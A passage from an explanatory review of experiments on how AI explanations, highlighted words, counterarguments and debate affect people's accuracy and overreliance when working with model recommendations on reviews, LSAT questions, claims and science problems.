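Yet the expert's highlights didn't make people measurably more accurate. Accuracy was slightly higher with the expert's highlights than with the model's on beer reviews, and slightly lower on book reviews. People's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation improves their decisions. Bansal and colleagues note that Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found the same mismatch.

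One reason may be that the expert chose passages for how convincing they were. When the model is wrong, a more convincing passage for its label makes the mistake more persuasive. The counterargument is also more convincing, but that doesn't help the reader choose between the two. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should inform people rather than just convince them. They cite a medical case in which an explanation of a model's overall behaviour helped doctors notice that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia.

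The expert's highlights couldn't reveal this kind of faulty reasoning because they didn't come from the model. If LIME highlights a neutral word such as "bottle" as strong evidence for "positive", a reader has reason to be suspicious, but the reader loses that clue when a person has chosen a sensible passage instead.

### Law-school questions with written arguments

The third task used 20 questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American exam that includes logical reasoning questions. Each question had four options. The model, a version of RoBERTa trained on similar questions, answered 65% of them correctly, close to the 67% that people scored in a pilot. Each question took about a minute, and participants had to answer two practice questions correctly before starting.

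Highlighted words can't easily show why one statement contradicts another, so participants read short written arguments instead. One researcher shortened the preparation book's explanation of each correct answer to at most two sentences, then wrote an argument for every other option in the same tone and at a similar length. This prevented people from spotting the right answer by the style of its argument, but it also meant that wrong recommendations came with arguments written to sound as good as those for correct ones.

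A two-sided display on this task showed arguments for the model's two most likely answers. A review has only two possible labels, so highlights for both always include the right one, but on a question with four options the model's top two choices can both be wrong. The recommendation and the counterargument then both support wrong answers.

The prediction and confidence score alone raised accuracy by a relative 20.1% over unassisted people, compared with 2.2% on book reviews, and the teams again achieved complementary performance. Adding written arguments produced no measurable further gain in accuracy. Participants still liked them. The model's help was useful according to 63% of those with adaptive explanations and 66% of those with two-sided ones, against 45% of those who saw only the prediction and confidence score.

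The LSAT result makes it less likely that counterarguments failed on the reviews only because coloured words are a crude format, but it rests on only seven wrong recommendations. Later, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in one of their two studies that prose arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, though they gave no overall advantage.

### How people used the help

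Two of the researchers sorted the survey's descriptions of how people had used the model, 30 from each assisted group on each task, and agreed with each other reasonably well. Across the three tasks, they found four general approaches:

| Approach | Answers |
|---|---|
| Used the model's answer as a starting guide | 190 (47%) |
| Decided first, then checked against the model | 102 (25%) |
| Mostly ignored the model | 90 (22%) |
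| Mostly followed the model | 23 (6%) |

People rarely admitted to following the model blindly. On the reviews they mostly used it as a starting guide, while on the LSAT they more often decided first and checked afterwards. The screen layout probably contributed to this difference. The review highlights were in the text itself, so people could hardly read a review without seeing them, while the LSAT screen kept the recommendation and arguments in a separate panel. Bansal and colleagues warn that showing the answer first can anchor people's judgement to it, and suggest testing displays that let people form their own view before they see the model's.

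Of the participants who had seen explanations, 138 (42%) mentioned using them. Among these, 27% on beer and 32% on books said that the highlights helped them read faster. Faster reading is a benefit if accuracy doesn't fall, but Bansal and colleagues didn't analyse whether people actually saved time. It could also plausibly lead to overreliance when highlights are one-sided, because a reader who skips from one coloured phrase to the next sees mainly the evidence for the recommended label. Two-sided highlights should reduce this risk, as long as the model identified the opposing words.

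Fewer people used explanations to check the model. About 17% of those who mentioned using the highlights on reviews did so, compared with 2% of those who mentioned using the written arguments on the LSAT. The difference may arise because checking an argument about a logic question takes more work than checking whether a highlighted word is relevant. One participant became cautious after noticing that "Marvin focuses on the wrong points at times."

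Another 54 people (13% of the whole sample) said they went with the model's answer when they couldn't decide. This works well if the model is usually right on items people find hard, as it often was on beer reviews. A counterargument could disrupt this strategy by making people unsure about more reviews.

In these answers, participants summarised their own behaviour over a whole session, so they may have left out habits they didn't notice. Someone who was strongly influenced by the model could sincerely describe it as a starting guide.

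### Why doubting the model is not enough

Bansal and colleagues suggest one possible reason why adaptive explanations changed agreement without improving accuracy: people who doubt a recommendation still have to find the right answer. On the LSAT, rejecting a wrong option leaves three others, so someone who then guesses is right only a third of the time. The reviews have only two labels, so the difficulty lies in deciding which recommendations to reject. The counterargument shows the evidence for the other label, but the reader still has to judge whether a sour taste outweighs a gorgeous colour.

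The other reason is that some errors come with high confidence. Each dataset had one such error, and the adaptive display showed it with a high score and highlights only for the recommended label, just as it did for the 24 correct recommendations above the threshold. Reading all 25 reviews carefully, at 17 seconds each, would take about seven minutes and yield at most one more right answer, worth five cents unless it also earned the participant a bonus. People had little reason to look for the error, and any rule based only on confidence will miss errors like it.

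To catch them, Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model could act as a devil's advocate and present its doubts even when it agrees with the person. It might start with a brief summary of the evidence for each alternative and let people ask for more detail. They didn't test this, and it would probably be difficult to do well. Above the confidence threshold, the model made 24 right recommendations for every wrong one, so showing a counterargument on each of those reviews would improve accuracy only if it raised the rejection rate for wrong recommendations more than 24 times as much as for right ones. On the low-confidence reviews, the adaptive display seems to have raised it about 2.6 times as much.

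## Other review-labelling experiments with highlighted words

In the beer and book experiment, everyone who saw highlights also saw the model's recommendation and confidence score. Two experiments on IMDb film reviews used different displays. One showed the highlighted words without the model's recommendation. The other showed the recommendation but filtered the highlights to keep only words that readers would consider relevant.

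### Highlights without the verdict

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, wanted to measure how well an explanation conveys a model's decision. They reasoned that a good explanation should let people reproduce the model's predictions quickly and accurately, even without being told what they are.

The experiment used 1,024 reviews of 400 to 1,000 characters, half of them positive and half negative according to the reviewer's star rating. The model, a logistic regression on single words, labelled about 87% of a larger test set correctly. Nine workers on Mechanical Turk labelled each review. For each label, the worker was randomly shown the plain review, the review with three words highlighted by LIME, or the review with three words highlighted by COVAR, a simpler method.

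COVAR measures how strongly each word is associated with each predicted label across many reviews, then highlights the words in the current review that score highest for the label the model predicts. It therefore tends to pick words that signal a sentiment in reviews generally, while LIME is designed to find words that matter to the prediction for the current review. All highlights were yellow, and nothing on the screen mentioned a model.

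| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Time per review | 8.9 s | 7.2 s | 6.7 s |
| Information transfer rate, model's predictions (bits/s) | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Information transfer rate, answer key (bits/s) | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Trust ratio | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |

Highlights made people faster and more accurate, and both effects were statistically significant. With COVAR, people produced about 7.6 correct labels a minute, compared with 5.3 without highlights. They were still less accurate than the model, which scored 87%, so this probably wasn't complementary performance, although Schmidt and Biessmann don't give the model's accuracy on these reviews.

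The workers were in a hurry. Few people can read a review of this length, very roughly 70 to 180 words, in nine seconds. Unassisted workers were right on 87% of positive reviews but only about 69% of negative ones. Hints about where to look help people who skim, and these hints came from a model that was more accurate than the workers.

### The information transfer rate and the trust ratio

Schmidt and Biessmann combined speed and agreement in one number, the information transfer rate:

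information transfer rate = *I*(human labels; model predictions) / *t*

Here *t* is the average response time, and *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one set of labels reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the sum of *p*(*h*, *m*) · log₂[*p*(*h*, *m*) / (*p*(*h*)*p*(*m*))] over all combinations of a human label *h* and a model label *m*. When two labels are equally common, the mutual information is 0 bits if the person and the model agree half the time, about 0.53 bits if they agree 90% of the time, and 1 bit if they always agree.

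A second rate, calculated with the answer key in place of the model's predictions, measures how quickly people produce correct information. COVAR raised this rate by 113%, and Schmidt and Biessmann say that explanations more than doubled productivity. The doubling depends on measuring in bits, because mutual information rises faster than accuracy in this range. The number of correct labels per minute rose by only about 45%.

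Their trust ratio divides the first rate by the second. It is above one when people's labels match the model's predictions more closely than they match the answer key. Both rates are divided by the same response time, which cancels out, so the ratio doesn't reflect how long people take to decide, although Schmidt and Biessmann say it does.

A ratio of one is a lenient threshold. With two labels, matching the model differs from matching the answer key only on reviews the model gets wrong, so the ratio goes above one roughly when people repeat more than half of the model's errors. If highlights raised that share from a third to nearly a half, the ratio would still be below one.

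Something like this seems to have happened with LIME. Multiplying each rate by the response time gives the bits per review, and from these it is possible to estimate how often people agreed with the model. If the model was right on 87% of these reviews, the figures are approximately:

| Estimated from the reported rates | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 74% | 81% | 88% |
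| Right where the model was right | 80% | 86% | 91% |
| Right where the model was wrong | 66% | 52% | 38% |

Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that people given LIME highlights did not tend to copy the model's mistakes, because the ratio was below one. On these estimates, though, LIME increased the share of model errors that people repeated from about 34% to 48%, and COVAR increased it to about 62%. These figures depend on the model's accuracy. If it was right on only 80% of the reviews, the share of its errors that people labelled correctly would still have fallen with COVAR, but from 60% to 42% instead of from 66% to 38%. The 1,024 reviews should include well over a hundred model errors, compared with eight per dataset in the beer and book experiment.

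Overall accuracy rose because the model was usually right. In the accuracy formula, COVAR gained about 11 points on the 87% of reviews where the model was right and lost about 28 points on the other 13%, for a net gain of roughly 6 points overall.

### How highlighted words give the verdict away

People can repeat a model's mistakes even when they don't see its prediction, because the highlighted words largely reveal it. Both methods highlight words that support the predicted label. In the invented beer review, a reader who sees "gorgeous", "creamy" and "wonderful" in yellow can easily guess that the model predicted "positive".

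Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested how well people could guess a review's label from such words alone. They trained a neural network on Amazon product reviews and selected 100 predictions with confidence above 90%, half of them wrong. Crowd workers saw only three fragments of each review, chosen to support the prediction, and guessed the label. A guess that matched the model's label scored 1 if the worker was confident and 0.5 if unsure. A guess of another label scored −1 or −0.5, and no preference scored 0.

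With words chosen by LIME, the average score was 0.74 where the model was right and 0.64 where it was wrong. With randomly chosen words, the scores were 0.10 and 0.02. Three words from LIME therefore conveyed the model's verdict nearly as well when it was wrong as when it was right. Hiding the recommendation but still showing the highlighted words leaves much of the recommendation's influence in place.

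COVAR's words probably conveyed the verdict even more clearly in the IMDb experiment, since they generally go with one sentiment. That would explain why COVAR produced both the highest accuracy and the most copied errors. Schmidt and Biessmann also tried highlighting random words, but only in a separate task where people sorted books into nine categories. This lowered the information transfer rate by 4.5%, so on that task highlighting didn't help unless it was on informative words.

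### A later IMDb experiment found the opposite

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used IMDb reviews again in *More Than Words*, with a stronger model, BERT, which labelled 92% of test reviews correctly. They highlighted either single words or whole sentences, up to 10% of the text. Unassisted people got 87% right, people with highlighted sentences 84%, and people with highlighted words 80%. Response times were almost the same in all three groups.

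The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the test treated all 2,150 labels as independent, even though each participant supplied 50 of them. With only 13 to 15 people per group, a few careless participants could have noticeably lowered a group's average. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence that highlights did harm. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general benefit as large as the one found in 2019.

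The most obvious difference is how carefully people read. Participants in the later experiment spent about 42 seconds per review, though probably on longer texts, and their unassisted accuracy was nine points higher. Someone who reads the whole review has little to gain from a few coloured words and may be distracted by them. Zafar and colleagues similarly suggest that the benefit depends on the difficulty of the task. On a harder task they cite, judging whether a Wikipedia article had a promotional tone, accuracy rose from 62% to 65% with highlighted sentences, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = 0.19).

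### Asking people which words matter

LIME often gives weight to words such as "this" or "movie", which don't help a reader identify the reviewer's opinion. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to filter out such words by predicting which highlighted words a person would consider relevant.

They deliberately trained their model, a version of BERT, on only 200 IMDb reviews so that it would make a fair number of mistakes. For each review, the standard display showed the model's prediction and coloured the ten words with the largest LIME weights, blue for positive and red for negative. The highlights could therefore include words that counted against the prediction, as the two-sided highlights in the beer and book experiment did.

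The selective version added two steps:

1. In the input step, people looked at ten example reviews and indicated which words mattered for judging the sentiment. The researchers chose examples whose influential words also appeared in many other reviews. With open-ended input, people wrote down the words themselves. With critique-based input, they agreed or disagreed with each word that the model had highlighted.
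2. In the selection step, a second, much simpler model went through the highlighted words of each new review and turned those it considered irrelevant grey. The grey words stayed visible, so people could still see that they had influenced the prediction.

Lai and colleagues call this second model the belief prediction model. It is a logistic regression that uses a numerical representation of a word's meaning to predict whether the person would call the word relevant. Words with similar meanings have similar representations, so if someone picks "excellent", the model will probably predict that they would also keep "superb". The researchers used the words people picked as positive training examples and sampled an equal number of unpicked words as negative ones. They didn't use people's explicit disagreements, because participants tended to reject any word that pointed against the review's overall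 sentiment, even if it was clearly an opinion word.

### Two studies of selective highlights

In the first study, 118 participants recruited through Prolific each labelled 20 reviews with the model's help. About 40 saw the standard highlights. Of the others, half first gave open-ended input and half gave critique-based input, and then they all saw highlights filtered by their answers.

Selective highlights did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.09), overreliance (p = 0.06) or time (p = 0.06). The open-ended group tended to be the fastest, the least accurate and the most prone to overreliance. Its filter had little data to learn from, because participants had named only 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones, compared with 52 for those who critiqued the model's choices. On one positive review that the model got wrong, the open-ended filter left "this" and "to" coloured as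 evidence for "negative", while the critique-based filter turned them grey.

People who provided input rated the model more useful and said they understood it better. They also found the task more mentally demanding, presumably because they had done more work.

The second study, with 161 new participants, removed the extra work. A majority vote of the critiques from the first study trained one filter for everyone. The researchers also changed how they chose reviews. Everyone in the first study had seen the same 20, and a large share of all mistakes fell on just two of them. In the second study, two groups saw randomly drawn reviews and two saw the original 20. With random reviews, selective highlights clearly helped:

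| Second study, random reviews | Standard highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the model | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Overreliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Underreliance | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Lai and colleagues report the first three rows, where the differences are significant. The underreliance figures can be calculated from the others, because the model was right on exactly half the reviews. Unlike the counterarguments in the beer and book experiment, the filter seems to have made people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. With either display, participants took about the same time and gave similar ratings for the model's usefulness and their workload, but those with selective highlights felt they understood the model better.

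The filter may have worked by removing misleading highlights. When the model was wrong, it raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct label from 35.9% in the standard display to 43.5%, compared with a rise from 77.7% to 79.2% when the model was right. A word such as "this" can push a classifier towards the wrong label, but no reader would count it as evidence. Turning such words grey means that more of the remaining highlights support the correct label.

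On the original 20 reviews, the same filter produced no significant improvement, and accuracy was slightly lower than with standard highlights. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set, which is reasonable given how much depended on two reviews. The random draws are better evidence because they came from 500 test reviews, about 74 of which the model got wrong. But each of the two groups had only about 40 people, and none of these studies has shown that the gain repeats on a second random sample.

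### A model that was wrong half the time

The classifier was 85.2% accurate on the test set but right on only half of the reviews that participants saw, because Lai and colleagues deliberately oversampled its errors. At its normal accuracy, a participant would have seen about three wrong recommendations in 20 reviews. Showing each participant ten let the researchers measure overreliance much more precisely.

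The cost is that the overall accuracy figures can't be compared with the model's usual performance. Both groups easily beat the model's 50% on these reviews, but so would almost anyone who read them. The accuracy formula gives a rough idea of what might happen in ordinary use. With standard highlights, people ended with the right label on 93.6% of right recommendations and 55.6% of wrong ones. For a model that is right 85.2% of the time, the team's accuracy would be

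0.852 × 0.936 + 0.148 × 0.556 ≈ 88.0%

With selective highlights, the same calculation gives 0.852 × 0.951 + 0.148 × 0.685 ≈ 91.2%. Both results are above the model's 85.2%, but the benefit of filtering shrinks from 7 points to about 3 because there are fewer errors to catch.

This projection assumes that people would treat each recommendation as they did in the experiment, which may not hold. Someone who notices that half the advice is wrong has good reason to check all of it, and would probably check less if only one recommendation in seven were wrong. Teams could correct somewhat fewer errors and still beat the model. If people kept 95.1% of the right labels, a team with selective highlights would need to correct more than 28% of the errors. With standard highlights, it would need to correct more than 37%.

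No group labelled the reviews without the model, so even a favourable projection could show only that teams beat the model, which is half of complementary performance. Unassisted people scored 87% in Zafar and colleagues' experiment, so 88% might be no real improvement on people alone, though the reviews and participants were different. Without an unassisted group, it is also impossible to tell how much of the 44.4% overreliance came from the advice.

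The experiment also didn't show anyone the recommendation without highlights, so it can't establish whether selective highlights would have beaten a plain recommendation. Selective highlights were better than cluttered ones, but they may only have undone harm that the clutter caused. On beer and book reviews, highlights did not beat a plain recommendation.

### When a useful word looks wrong

Filtering by relevance depends on people being able to tell which words matter, and the results weren't always sensible. "No", "not" and "bad" were among the highlighted words that the critique-based filter most often turned grey, and the open-ended filter often removed "best".

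Some words are good evidence of the opposite sentiment to the one they suggest. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, looked for such words in classifiers trained on Amazon reviews from five product categories. "Problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write phrases like "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative review, because people expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. "Minutes" predicted a positive review for car products, which people installed in minutes, but a negative one for pet products, which broke within minutes.

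The researchers asked 300 participants to judge four such words each. The group without help chose the right sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. The other groups saw one or two of three aids: a pie chart of how often the word appeared in positive and negative reviews, a set of example reviews, or common phrases containing the word.

The pie chart helped people choose the right sentiment, but they had trouble describing when the word would convey it, and they didn't find the system more understandable or trustworthy. Typical phrases helped with both choosing and describing. Example reviews took longer to read and did not significantly improve people's choices. Combining the pie chart with phrases or examples worked best. Qu and colleagues found that none of the aids measurably increased workload.

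Participants in this study judged single words and didn't label reviews, so it can't show whether highlighting phrases would make a team more accurate. But it exposes a risk in selective highlights. If a reader sees "problems" coloured as positive evidence and calls it irrelevant, the filter may learn to hide a word that is usually highlighted correctly. Highlighting "no more problems" as a unit would avoid the misunderstanding.

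### Evidence and counter-evidence without the review

In another of their tasks, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni imitated a system that refers uncertain cases to a person. They chose 100 Amazon reviews on which the model's confidence was below 70%. The model had misclassified half of them. Workers saw the predicted label, its probability and up to three fragments supporting each of the two labels, but not the full review. They then guessed the true label and said whether they were confident. Three workers answered each question.

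A right answer earned 1 point if confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. Since the model was right on exactly half the reviews, someone who always followed it with the same confidence would average zero.

Most of the nine methods for choosing fragments scored close to that. The best, based on decision trees that imitated the network, averaged 0.10, and LIME averaged 0.02. Randomly chosen words averaged 0.05, which was not significantly worse than the best method. With every method, people scored about 0.5 when the model was right and lost nearly as much when it was wrong. They seem to have mostly followed the prediction, whichever fragments they saw.

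This is a harder test of counterarguments than showing people the whole review, where they can check what a word means in context. One review in the dataset complained that a pair of tongs "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". LIME gave "comfortably" as evidence for "positive" and "not" as evidence for "negative", and nobody could work out the complaint from those two words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME did poorly because it found convincing words for both labels, which left people undecided, and because single words gave them no context for choosing between the labels.

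## Written arguments for both answers

LIME can colour only words that are already in the review, but a person or a language model writing a counterargument in prose can misquote the review or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. For example, a language model asked to defend "positive" for the invented beer review might write that the reviewer loved the beer's look and smell and had one small reservation about the taste. That would be fluent but misleading, because the reviewer poured half the glass away.

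Written arguments can also explain why "down the sink" outweighs "gorgeous", which readers have to work out for themselves when they only see highlighted words. But a reader who gets a written case for each label has to judge between them, and the better-written case may be for the wrong label. Written arguments brought no measurable gain on the law-school questions, but a researcher wrote them all, so that result doesn't show what happens when a language model writes both sides.

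### Checking claims with ChatGPT's help

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 people through Prolific to decide whether claims were true or false. Crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each participant checked ten true and ten false claims from a pool of 200.

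A search system found ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT, wrote explanations based on them. A one-sided explanation gave the model's verdict and its reasons. A two-sided explanation had one paragraph on why the claim was true and one on why it was false, without saying which the model believed. Each of the five groups had 16 people:

| What people saw | Right where the model was right | Right where the model was wrong | Overall |
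|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

The model was right on 78% of the claims. The approximate figures in the last column were calculated from that percentage and the other two columns. Every kind of help raised accuracy above the 59% that people reached with the claim alone, but no group beat the model.

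The one-sided explanation led people to accept 65% of the model's wrong verdicts. Unassisted people got 51% of the same claims wrong, so about 14 points of that overreliance came from the explanation. With arguments for both verdicts, people got 44% of these claims wrong, 21 points less than with the one-sided explanation, but their accuracy fell 14 points on the claims where the model was right. Both changes were statistically significant. The loss mattered more because the model was right on 78% of the claims. The 21-point gain on the other 22% adds about 5 points to overall accuracy, and the 14-point loss removes about 11.

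The two-sided group didn't see the model's verdict, so some of the drop in overreliance may have come from hiding the verdict and not from adding the counterargument. In the beer and book experiment, by contrast, the recommendation stayed on the screen with both sets of highlights.

Participants' comments give some idea of how they chose between the two paragraphs. In about 42% of the comments, people said they had compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, they had noticed that both paragraphs supported the same answer. This happened because GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to follow its instructions and argued for the side it had been told to oppose. The failure was useful to readers because it suggested that the model had no good case for the other side, but they would lose this clue with a model that followed instructions more reliably.

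A careful reader can catch some bad arguments without looking anything up. To refute the claim about Neptune, for example, the model cited proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had already been there. Invented facts are harder to catch. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in wins, one paragraph placed him third and the other fifth. Fifth is correct, but a reader who sees only the two paragraphs can't tell which is right.

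The passages were at least as useful as the two-sided explanations. Participants' accuracy was 79% with the passages and 73% with the two-sided explanations when the model was right, and 54% and 56% when it was wrong. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation. Adding the one-sided explanation to the passages didn't significantly improve accuracy, whether the model was right or wrong. All these comparisons are rough because each participant saw, on average, only four or five claims that the model had got wrong.

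### Debate about a story the reader hasn't read

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested single-turn debate, in which each side makes its case once and a judge then picks a winner. Google DeepMind also used this format in one condition of a fact-checking experiment. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to write the arguments, because they wanted to know whether such arguments help before anyone trained a model to produce them.

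The questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Each question had one right and one wrong option, and the researchers picked wrong options that had tempted earlier readers. For each option, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and chose one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a $0.10 bonus each time a judge picked the right answer they had argued for and $0.50 each time a judge picked the wrong one, so they had good reason to make the argument for the wrong answer persuasive.

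The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds per question and learned the right answer afterwards. They could open the story but had no time to read it through. The researchers report accuracy for three sets of questions, which differ in how they had chosen the wrong option:

| What judges saw | Accuracy in the three sets |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3% to 74.0% |
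| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The quotations helped, but adding arguments didn't. In all three sets, accuracy was a little lower with both than with quotations alone. Judges who had both still did better than judges who had only the story, but the quotations can explain that. No model recommended an answer, so the experiment can't compare right advice with wrong advice, or a team with a model working alone.

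For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so neither side pointed out flaws in the other. They tested this in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten professional writers criticised the existing arguments and added quotations of their own. The judges, who were the 16 best performers from a pilot, had five minutes for each judgement and could abstain.

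The rebuttals didn't help either. Judges gave the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% with the arguments, and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to 21%, though none of these differences was significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments made almost no difference to the share of wrong answers.

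Two annotators graded a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and gave higher grades to those for the right answer than to those for the wrong one. Judges could have used this difference in quality, but it didn't lead to better answers. The average grade for all arguments was above 7 out of 10, so even the arguments for wrong answers must often have been decent.

These judges had a harder job than someone labelling a review, because they were choosing between accounts of a story they hadn't read. A person labelling sentiment can see the whole text. The negative result therefore applies only partly to sentiment labelling, but it shows that an argument may add little once the reader has the relevant quotations.

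### False trust in answers to science problems

Newer language models often show a reasoning trace, the text they produce before the final answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these traces with several other explanations, including one with arguments against the model's answer. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

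Their 125 participants had finished high school and judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer. DeepSeek R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had solved the problems. Each participant saw eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

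| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Another DeepSeek model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they may not reflect how R1 reached its answer. People who saw only supporting arguments accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but also slightly more wrong ones. Adding arguments against the answer made people less likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They still accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation.

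Palod and colleagues say that this was the only condition to improve both, but in their own figures the summaries also improved both, by smaller amounts. The two-sided group was no more accurate overall than the group with reasoning traces (60.4% each), and it reached that score by accepting fewer answers of both kinds.

The differences are small for an experiment of this size. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if every judgement were independent, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, as large as the two-sided group's improvement over no explanation. The main text reports no significance tests. The result is worth following up, but it doesn't establish that two-sided arguments reduce both kinds of error.

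The study can't show whether the teams did better than people or the AI alone. Nobody worked through all the problems alone, and participants could reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. All five groups scored above the 50% that someone would have got by accepting every answer, but the researchers had fixed that figure by choosing equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Participants were more likely to say an explanation helped them understand the model when it gave only supporting arguments (83%) than when it gave both sides (72%). As with the expert's highlights on beer and book reviews, the explanation people liked best was not the one that helped them most.

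### Taking the opposing case from a second model

The two-sided explanations described so far all required someone to argue for each answer, even when no good argument existed. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) instead used a second model that actually predicted the other label. Its explanations were LIME highlights rather than prose, but the experiment shows whether the source of a counterargument matters.

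They used the genuine and fake hotel reviews from Lai and Tan's study. The main model was 87% accurate on the test set and the second, a small neural network, 79%. Participants judged 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed. The main model was right on 12 of these and the second model on the other 8. About 45 people were in each of four groups:

- One group saw only the main model's prediction.
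- One group also saw highlights that supported the prediction.
- The dissent group saw those highlights, followed by a line saying that another model predicted the opposite and highlights from that model.
- The last group saw highlights for both labels, all from the main model.

The dissent group accepted significantly fewer of the main model's wrong predictions than the group with one-sided highlights, and also fewer than the group with two-sided highlights from the main model alone (p = 0.009). The second difference may come from the extra line of text rather than the highlights, because only the dissent group read that another model disagreed.

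Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues present this as a success because overreliance fell without reducing accuracy. But if people corrected more of the model's errors and their total score stayed the same, they must also have rejected more of its right predictions. With 12 right and 8 wrong predictions, each 15-point drop in overreliance would mean a rise of about 10 points in underreliance.

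How often people agreed with the model gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels match no more than chance would produce and 1 when they match completely. Kappa was 0.34 for people shown one-sided highlights. It was 0.115 for 45 people who later judged the reviews unassisted, and close to that for the dissent group. If chance agreement was 50% and the one-sided and dissent groups were equally accurate, the dissent cut acceptance of wrong predictions by about 14 percentage points and of right ones by about 9.

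The dissenting arguments seem to have cancelled the effect of the model's advice. People who saw them gave significantly different answers from unassisted people on only one of the 20 reviews, no more than chance would produce. On these reviews, unassisted people scored 61% and the model scored 60%. No group with help differed significantly from the unassisted score, so no team beat either people or the model alone.

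The equal accuracy also depends on how the researchers chose the reviews. They report that the models disagreed on 32 of 320 test reviews. Exactly one model is right on each of those, so accuracies of 87% and 79% would leave the second model right on only about 3 of the 32. The experiment used eight reviews that the second model got right, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. Still, in ordinary use, the weaker of two models is normally wrong in most of their disagreements.

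In the third experiment of *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin had 336 Mechanical Turk workers label the sentiment of texts with a model's recommendation, and let some of them ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once showed less overreliance and no more underreliance on the model than comparable people who never saw second opinions, but only when the second opinions agreed with the model relatively often.

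That result is some of the better evidence that opposing advice can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, but it comes only from people who chose to ask for a second opinion. They may have been more careful to begin with, and comparing them with similar people can't fully remove that difference. The benefit did not appear across everyone who had the option to ask.

### When is the trade worth making?

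Whether less overreliance is worth more underreliance depends on how often the model is right. If a counterargument lowers acceptance of wrong advice by *g* percentage points and of right advice by *l*, the accuracy formula for two labels puts the break-even model accuracy at

*a* = *g* / (*g* + *l*)

Below this accuracy the counterargument helps overall, and above it the counterargument does harm. Here are the results for three experiments, each comparing a two-sided display with a one-sided one:

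| Experiment | Fall in acceptance of wrong advice | Fall in acceptance of right advice | Break-even model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, claims | 21 points | 14 points | 60% |
| Palod and colleagues, science problems | 11 points | 6 points | 64% |
| Reingold and colleagues, hotel reviews (estimated) | about 14 points | about 9 points | about 60% |

The break-even points are surprisingly close, but each has a wide margin of error, and the one for hotel reviews assumes equal accuracy on a set where the model scored 60%. The figure for science problems counts rejecting a wrong answer as a success, even though the person might not find the right one. All three experiments support the claim that counterarguments make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice. Acceptance of wrong advice fell further than acceptance of right advice, so the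 tradeoff is better than if people had simply become more sceptical of everything.

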